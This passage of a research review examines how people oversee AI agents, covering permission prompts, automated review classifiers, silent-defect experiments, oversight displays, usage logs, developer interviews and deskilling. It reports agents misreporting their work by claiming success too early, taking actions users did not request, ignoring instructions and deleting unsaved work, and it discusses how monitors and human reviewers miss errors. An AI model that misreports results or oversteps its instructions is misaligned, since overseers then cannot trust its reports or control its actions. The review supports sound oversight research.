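In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the statement that the agent built the attachment from individual invoices and would now send it to the auditor. The statement does not include a judgment that this is a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the agent's actions with the instruction to send only totals.

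Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information around its effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement gave no advantage on violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

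Better prompts also take longer to read. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them at 33 seconds each, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions. The statements that participants read were always correct, but a working system would have to produce them itself. In a separate test, the program designed to produce them detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no help with the rest.

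### Reviewing finished code

An overseer can refuse a harmful command, but an agent can also produce a silent defect, an error that sets off no alarm and passes every visible check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find such errors before they hand over an agent's work. The agent had already written the code when participants began to examine it, so the results concern review at hand-over and not supervision during a run.

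The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed the automatic checks for the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants learned how their three solutions had done.

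One task was to add up a club member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and the automatic checks did not cover this. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They went beyond the compulsory check in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 54.3% of tasks in the second round, compared with 30.6% in the first. One participant said that failing a task unexpectedly had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement may reflect suspicion as well as practice, and overseers who are not told when they fail may not improve in the same way.

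#### Where the review broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how each of the 71 reviews ended. In six, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, the participant did something general, such as asking the agent to "check" its code, and in five they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, the participant exposed the defect with their own test but misread the result. In four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The other 28 reviews succeeded, two of them because the participant read the code and corrected it by hand.

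Most failures were therefore not due to idleness. An employer who counts tests or messages to the agent would have rated many of these participants as diligent. After 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they found the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

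Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference is probably time spent repairing the code after finding the defect. Participants also went without typing for a larger share of the successful tasks, which is consistent with reading or thinking. Measurements of gaze, heart activity and breathing did not reliably predict whether a participant would find the defect.

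#### Skill and recent failures

Beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that overseers need to know the subject of the work more than the tool that produces it. But the percentages are uncertain, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill.

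A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks directly after one with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The 9.1% figure is based on only six people. Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues describe the short-lived effect as suggestive.

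The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the task about charges, but only 8% in another. The overall detection rate would therefore change with a different selection of defects, and an employer cannot infer from it what share of an agent's errors a programmer will catch.

### Displays that help people follow the work

If people miss errors because an agent's work is hard to follow, a clearer display might help. Three teams have tested this with spreadsheets, web searches and short creative projects.

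#### Spreadsheets in steps

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or a calculation, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user can see an explanation, the formula and the cells it affects. They can ask questions or correct that one step. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the earlier version for comparison.

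Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. With PISTA, participants explained more fully what the agent had done, mentioning an average of 4.38 relevant points, compared with 2.94 with the other version. They also felt more in control, and their instructions were about half as long.

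The finished spreadsheets were hardly any better with PISTA, meeting 53% of the requirements compared with 50% for the ordinary agent. Participants identified 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but that count includes problems that PISTA pointed out. With only sixteen participants, the experiment can't rule out a useful improvement, but it gives little reason to expect a large one. One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", so a display that makes checking easier may also make people check less.

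#### Traces of web searches

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with an agent that searches the web. It reports three studies of twelve people each, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

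The second study compared three summaries of a finished search. People found 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step incorrectly.

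For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. The new display cut the time people took to find errors from 271 seconds to 230. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers.

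When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks next to the requirements may have contributed to the higher confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick.

#### Short waits

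Both of the other displays work only if the user is willing to look at them. Pu and colleagues, whose interviews showed why people find watching an agent unrewarding, also tested a way to keep users involved while the agent works. Their program, Sidecar, is a chat panel next to the agent. It lists choices the agent has made without instructions, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. Sidecar can answer questions about the agent's work but cannot change that work.

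Sixteen people completed one task with Sidecar and one without it. Half built small web applications and half made short videos, with typical waits of a little over a minute. Participants spent 13% of the waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Six of them noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One person realised that the agent was building the wrong sort of game and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the result.

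The extra involvement raised participants' median rating of mental demand from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, and many paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code. The experiment did not measure whether the finished work was better or whether people caught more of the agent's errors. Several participants said novelty had added to their interest, which might fade after a few weeks.

### Should automated review replace approval?

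Anthropic concludes from its tests that an automated check should replace routine approval by the user. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Sabouri and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from PISTA, arguing that meaningful oversight requires "active participation in decisions as they are made" and that improving the review of finished work is not enough.

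Anthropic tested whether people and a classifier stop damaging commands, whereas the danger in the spreadsheet tasks was that the agent would misunderstand what the user wanted, for instance by treating two names as different because one had a capital letter. A classifier that looks for destructive or unauthorised actions isn't designed to block a harmless formula that calculates the wrong thing. Auto mode also lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, so the classifier would not have checked the code that ignored refunds.

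For routine commands that are recognisably dangerous, the evidence favours automated review. The testers' detection rate was only 17% even early in the session, and they caught almost nothing that auto mode had missed. Asking them less often might have kept them fresher, but the low early rate suggests that this would not have been enough on its own. A prompt that explains an action's consequences may help more, as Hossain and colleagues found.

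The case for participation is strongest where only the user can say what the right result is. But its supporters have mainly shown that taking part helps people understand the work better and feel more in control, and have not shown that it produces fewer errors than careful review at the end. PISTA's tasks took about 15 minutes, and nobody has tested whether users would still read each explanation after a day of such work.

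People sometimes do at least as well as an automated reviewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, a second had a model review them, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

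The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. This implies that asking people to approve each action worked about as well as automated review, or slightly better. The participants judged everyday actions instead of programming commands, and only 18 of them, so they had little time to form a habit.

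Yan's results also count against the popular compromise of having users write rules once for the system to apply. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. They then approved 133 of the unrequested actions themselves, while only 15 went through automatically. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, because participants may have liked some actions they had not requested.

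Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. None of these experiments tested an experienced engineer reviewing such a change to a system they are responsible for. The advice is reasonable, given the classifier's misses, but it depends on the engineer reading more carefully than the testers did.

#### How often the agent goes wrong

The researchers knew which actions or answers were wrong, so they could count the errors that people missed, which is hard to do from records of ordinary use. But they also decided how often the agent would make errors.

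| Experiment | How often the agent went wrong | Share of errors people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short descriptions | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 4 of 8 answers | 54% |

The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that rarity caused the low rate in the first row, though that explanation would fit the older findings on rare signals. Researchers could test it in a longer experiment by having people supervise an agent on their own projects for weeks and planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions at different frequencies.

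## Usage records and interviews on how people inspect agents at work

Usage records cover people's own projects, where agents make mistakes as often as they normally would. A company that runs an agent can count how often users approve, refuse or interrupt its work, but it can't tell from the counts why they did so. Interviews and surveys provide reasons, but they cover far fewer people and rely on memory. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

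### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot establish this. If 2% of commands should be refused, someone who judged every command perfectly would still approve 98% of them, only two percentage points fewer than someone who approved them all without reading. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users don't accept everything an agent proposes. But a plan covers a whole task, so it gives them more to disagree with, and some users may reject a plan only to have a detail changed.

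Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose language such as Python. The second kind of rule permits almost as much in practice as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. At some point, 62% of users had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

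The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see and leaves out every command that ran under a standing permission or in a session without prompts.

Automated review reduces the number of prompts further. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a classifier at Cursor, a company that makes a rival programming tool. The classifier reviews actions that no standing rule or isolated environment covers, and blocks about 4% of them. The agent can often find a safer alternative by itself, so the system interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations. Some corporate customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how carefully people read the requests that still reach them.

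### From approving steps to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

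People who give an agent more freedom also stop it more often, and Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise it differently. Suppose an agent is about to edit the wrong file. A new user, who acts as a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, sees a permission prompt and refuses. An experienced user who has turned prompts off acts as a switch instead, pressing stop when the edit appears on the screen. Both have corrected the same error, but only the second correction counts as an interruption.

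Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings required new users to approve each action. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have preferred this style from the start.

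The two rates are also separate averages, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. Some may have switched off approval prompts and stopped watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That share could be appropriate if few turns need correction, but the records don't show how many did.

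Users sometimes interrupt agents for reasons other than oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved in the tasks where an agent has the most opportunities to make mistakes.

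### Objections after the agent has stopped

*SWE-chat*, a study by outside researchers (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, so most visible corrections came after the agent had stopped.

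The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted the agent more often than it asked questions, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite for Claude Code. The early adopters in the Baumann study may work differently from typical customers. If agents rarely ask, users have to notice misunderstandings themselves.

The number of objections people raise is a poor measure of whether they catch the important errors. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the writing, yet the agent-written changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work. This gap does not measure the quality of the review, because an automatic scanner counted the weaknesses and the projects may have differed in other ways.

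In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. In eleven episodes, the agent caused damage that was hard to reverse, for example by deleting work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

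The logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. Of those resolutions, 91.49% followed an explicit objection, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. The method partly explains this apparent dependence on human correction, because an episode counted only if a developer had objected. The analysis therefore left out errors that the agent fixed before anyone complained.

The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, often by claiming success too early. A user who relies on the agent's closing summary would miss these errors. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent overall, but a larger share of them involved false reports.

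### Is manual approval followed by more harm?

Anthropic also compared the outcomes of manual approval and auto mode, its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model rated each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate harm the user requested from harm the agent caused with less direction.

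Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. The flagged sessions would include about six cases of serious harm under manual approval (6.3% of 100) and seven in auto mode (2.4% of 300). Auto mode would look safer by percentage even though it had slightly more cases of serious harm. Anthropic does not report what share of each kind of session its systems flagged, or how many sessions it compared.

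Users also chose the mode themselves, since auto mode did not become the default until August. People may have kept manual approval for work on live databases, where any mistake is serious, and used auto mode for safer projects. In that case, more harm would occur in manual sessions even if both kinds of review worked equally well. To measure the effect of the review itself, researchers would have to randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes.

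The result is consistent with Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 testers, in which auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. Some harm occurred despite manual approval, which suggests that manual approval does not reliably prevent serious harm. But the result does not show that switching to auto mode would cut a particular user's risk by more than half.

### Seventeen developers describe their practice

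For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and distinguished four forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions, listed things the agent must not delete, wrote standing instructions | They knew little about how the agent worked, and it sometimes ignored instructions |
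| Joint planning | Revised plans with the agent, split up tasks, wrote key pieces of code themselves | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at the agent's actions and explanations, stopped it when necessary | The explanations could be confidently wrong |
| Post hoc review | Read the code, ran tests, asked for repairs | The code was unfamiliar, and each repair meant another review |

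#### Why few people watched

The developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had already divided the work into small tasks. One developer's agent typically ran for "a few dozen seconds to a minute", so the developer would gain little by watching it instead of waiting for the result.

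This explanation implies that monitoring should become more valuable as tasks get longer. Some participants already ran agents for 15 to 25 minutes, mainly those who were working on prototypes or who used agents especially heavily. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not test whether longer runs led people to watch more.

Developers relied on signs that required little reading, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. These signs can reveal an agent that is stuck or drifting from its task, but they give no warning of early mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file in the first minute.

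#### Why corrections often failed

Developers who noticed a problem could not always correct it during the run. Two participants described mid-run corrections as inefficient and unreliable. One gave the agent the right context, but that did not fix the problem, so the developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. The agent's earlier mistakes remained in the conversation and may have continued to influence it.

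If correcting an agent means restarting its task, the time needed to act includes the time to redo the work. This gives developers another reason to keep tasks small, since a one-minute task can be redone quickly, while a three-hour database migration may be impossible to restart once the agent has changed the outside world.

#### Four shortcuts in review

Post hoc review was the form of oversight that participants discussed most. Because they could not examine everything, they used four shortcuts.

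Some people treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, but Zhou and colleagues observed that agents do not always do what they list.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several participants recognised that this check is only as reliable as the tests. Code with silent defects, like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, passes every test.

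A third shortcut was to skim the code, its function names or the agent's summary of its changes. One developer asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through the program. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but the agent under review produces the summaries and diagrams.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and was more confident in the results when they agreed. Agreement is less useful as evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

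Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for prototypes, which some participants let agents build almost without restrictions, since reading every line would cancel much of the time saved. Trusting an agent on an unfamiliar subject is harder to defend in important work, because developers then review least when they are least able to spot an error by chance. At least one participant read and approved every line of serious software.

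Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did Dhanorkar and colleagues. Confidentiality rules had discouraged developers at other companies from taking part. The other five participants described similar experiences, but the group still cannot represent developers in general. Interviews with 17 people can show that a shortcut exists and why it appeals to them, but not how common it is.

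### Larger surveys from 2026

Two later surveys suggest that intervening while an agent is running is common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents during a run.

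These figures do not conflict with the low interruption rates in the logs, because surveys count people and logs count turns. Someone who interrupts 4.5% of turns, independently of one another, has a chance of interrupting at least once in 20 turns of

1 − 0.955^20 ≈ 60%.

Such a person can leave most turns alone and still truthfully report intervening when needed. The surveys are harder to reconcile with the finding that live monitoring was rare among the 17 developers. Agents may have been doing longer tasks by 2026, and "watching output" could also include the quick glances that Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count as sustained monitoring.

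When Salerno and colleagues asked about permission prompts, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver.

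In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers can inspect an agent's code later, but a command that exposes a password may leave no sign in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.

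Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be reasonable. But it gives organisations little reason to expect warnings alone to make people read approval prompts.

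Salerno and colleagues conclude that if a tool learns a user's preferences from past decisions and treats every click as a preference, it could give an agent standing permission for something the user approved without paying attention. Someone who has approved the same kind of request 50 times may want the agent to do it automatically, or they may have been tired or in a hurry.

### Where records and interviews agree

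Both kinds of evidence suggest that people pay more attention to plans and results than to individual actions. In the records, users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, and object to finished work about ten times as often as they interrupt. The developers interviewed likewise put most of their effort into planning and into reviewing work afterward. The two sources have different weaknesses, since interviews rely on memory and logs contain only what a company records, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone.

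They also show that people often step in because the agent has misunderstood them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. In Anthropic's records, people most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction. An interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people guard against rare, dangerous actions.

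Neither usage records nor interviews can establish whether someone read a prompt before approving it. A log contains the same approval whether the user studied the command or clicked without looking. Response times would help identify clicks that were too fast for reading, but a long delay might only mean that the user was doing something else. Interviewees have to remember how carefully they handled hundreds of similar prompts, and they may want to appear diligent.

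Errors that nobody noticed are also missing from usage logs and interviews, because developers can't object to or describe errors they didn't see. Tang and colleagues add that logs omit work that developers silently reject or repair themselves outside the conversation. Researchers can therefore measure how often people intervene in real work, but not what share of an agent's errors they catch.

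## Field evidence on the inspector's expertise, tools and access

How many errors an overseer catches depends partly on what the overseer knows, which records the system keeps, and which of those records the overseer may see. Researchers have measured some of these effects outside the laboratory, in software work, hospitals and on public roads.

### Knowing the task and knowing the system

An overseer can know a lot about the task and little about the system, or the reverse. An accountant who supervises an AI agent may know how a company's accounts should balance without knowing that the agent sometimes reports success too early. Article 14 of the AI Act stresses knowledge of the system's capacities and limits, but someone who understands these well can still approve a wrong total if they have no idea what the right one should be.

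Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that knowledge of the task matters a great deal. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on five levels, considering how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than the reverse.

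Job titles did not count toward expertise. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at a Python task if they state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong.

| Outcome of the session | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
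| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failure with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, so the gap does not simply reflect experts choosing easier tasks. Being a programmer mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs had firm evidence of success, compared with 29% of those by people in other jobs. This is compatible with the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where better programmers found more silent defects, since the task in that experiment was programming itself.

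The study derives both the expertise rating and the outcome from the same transcript, so a user may look like an expert partly because the session went well, and the large sample doesn't correct for this. A passing test or a user's thanks can also count as firm evidence of success, even if the code has a silent defect. The results are good evidence that people who know the task steer an agent better and recover from trouble more often, but they don't show how many hidden errors those people catch.

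Experts also have more to inspect. A novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Across all users, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. So even a knowledgeable user leaves most of the detailed choices to the agent and has to find the bad ones afterwards.

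### Does skill fade when a machine helps?

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer use. Colonoscopy offers a way to test this in the field. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

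Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

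Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind with the highest risk of cancer) found per examination hardly changed.

AI days were chosen at random, but whether an examination came before or after the software was introduced was not random, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists general trends, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination for over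 a third of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

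| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. But the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Those doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

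The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to help, without having lost the ability to search.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. A short-term effect seems plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that the skill is permanently lost.

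### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Colonoscopy software only marks things for the doctor, who still does the examination, whereas an AI agent does most of the job, so the person in charge gets less practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

One argument is that people can catch an agent's mistakes only if they follow what it is doing, question its output and know the work. They keep these abilities by looking for evidence, comparing explanations and building up knowledge, but an agent takes over much of that. Agents also write fluent, confident reports that people tend to accept. If a developer treats every approval as a sign of good work and trains the next agent on it, approvals from tired people could teach that agent to write reports that are easy to skim, and its overseer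 would then be even less careful.

Some parts of this argument are much better supported than others. Experiments and usage records give good reason to think that people's attention slips when they approve one action after another. Lasting loss of skill is much less certain, as the colonoscopy studies show. Nobody has measured the training loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential loop. They present no new data, and some of the evidence they cite is indirect. For example, they cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which does not establish that those people became worse at finding errors.

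In Anthropic's session study, intermediate users did almost as well as experts. This suggests that an expert who got somewhat rusty might still supervise an agent well enough, but a newcomer who never learned the work would do much worse. The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors do not settle the question about newcomers, because each doctor had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Someone who learns programming entirely through agents starts without comparable experience.

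Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results themselves, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. In the silent-defect experiment, people found more errors in the second round, after learning how they had done in the first.

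Their remedies include working regularly without AI, writing down one's own judgement before seeing the agent's, and planting known errors to check whether the overseer still catches them. Planted errors would let an organisation calculate its overseers' detection rate. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff for other purposes.

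### Logs, metrics, traces and replay

Expertise is of little use without a record to examine. Suppose an online shop's AI agent pays out far too many refunds one afternoon. Engineers have several kinds of record that could help them investigate.

| Record | What it might show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Metric: a number tracked over time | Refunds per hour doubled after 2 p.m. | Which refunds were wrong |
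| Log: a list of dated events | The agent refunded €80 on order 412 at 14:03 | Why it did so |
| Execution trace: the linked steps of one run | The agent read the complaint, looked up the order, opened an outdated refund policy and paid | Whether other runs went wrong in the same way |
| Replay: a rerun from the recorded inputs | With the current policy, the agent refuses the refund | Whether the live agent would have done the same |

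Metrics are the quickest to read, so they are good for noticing trouble, but an overseer who has only metrics may not know what to correct. A trace is better for finding the cause.

Replay is harder with an AI agent than with ordinary software because a language model may answer differently the second time. Engineers can feed in the recorded answers instead, but then they learn only what happened, not what the agent would do after a change. Replay also requires a copy of the agent's environment. Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop to an earlier moment, but engineers can't do that with real customers and banks.

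Programmers can use a more direct method on their own machine, where nobody else is waiting for the program. A tool called a debugger stops the program at a chosen line, displays its stored values and continues one step at a time. If engineers froze the live shop like this, customers could not pay, and other programs would abandon unanswered requests or resend them, creating new faults while the engineers looked for the old one. A large service also runs on many machines, and stopping one does not stop the rest.

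Engineers usually record events while a service runs and study faults on a copy, although they may lose details that nobody chose to record.

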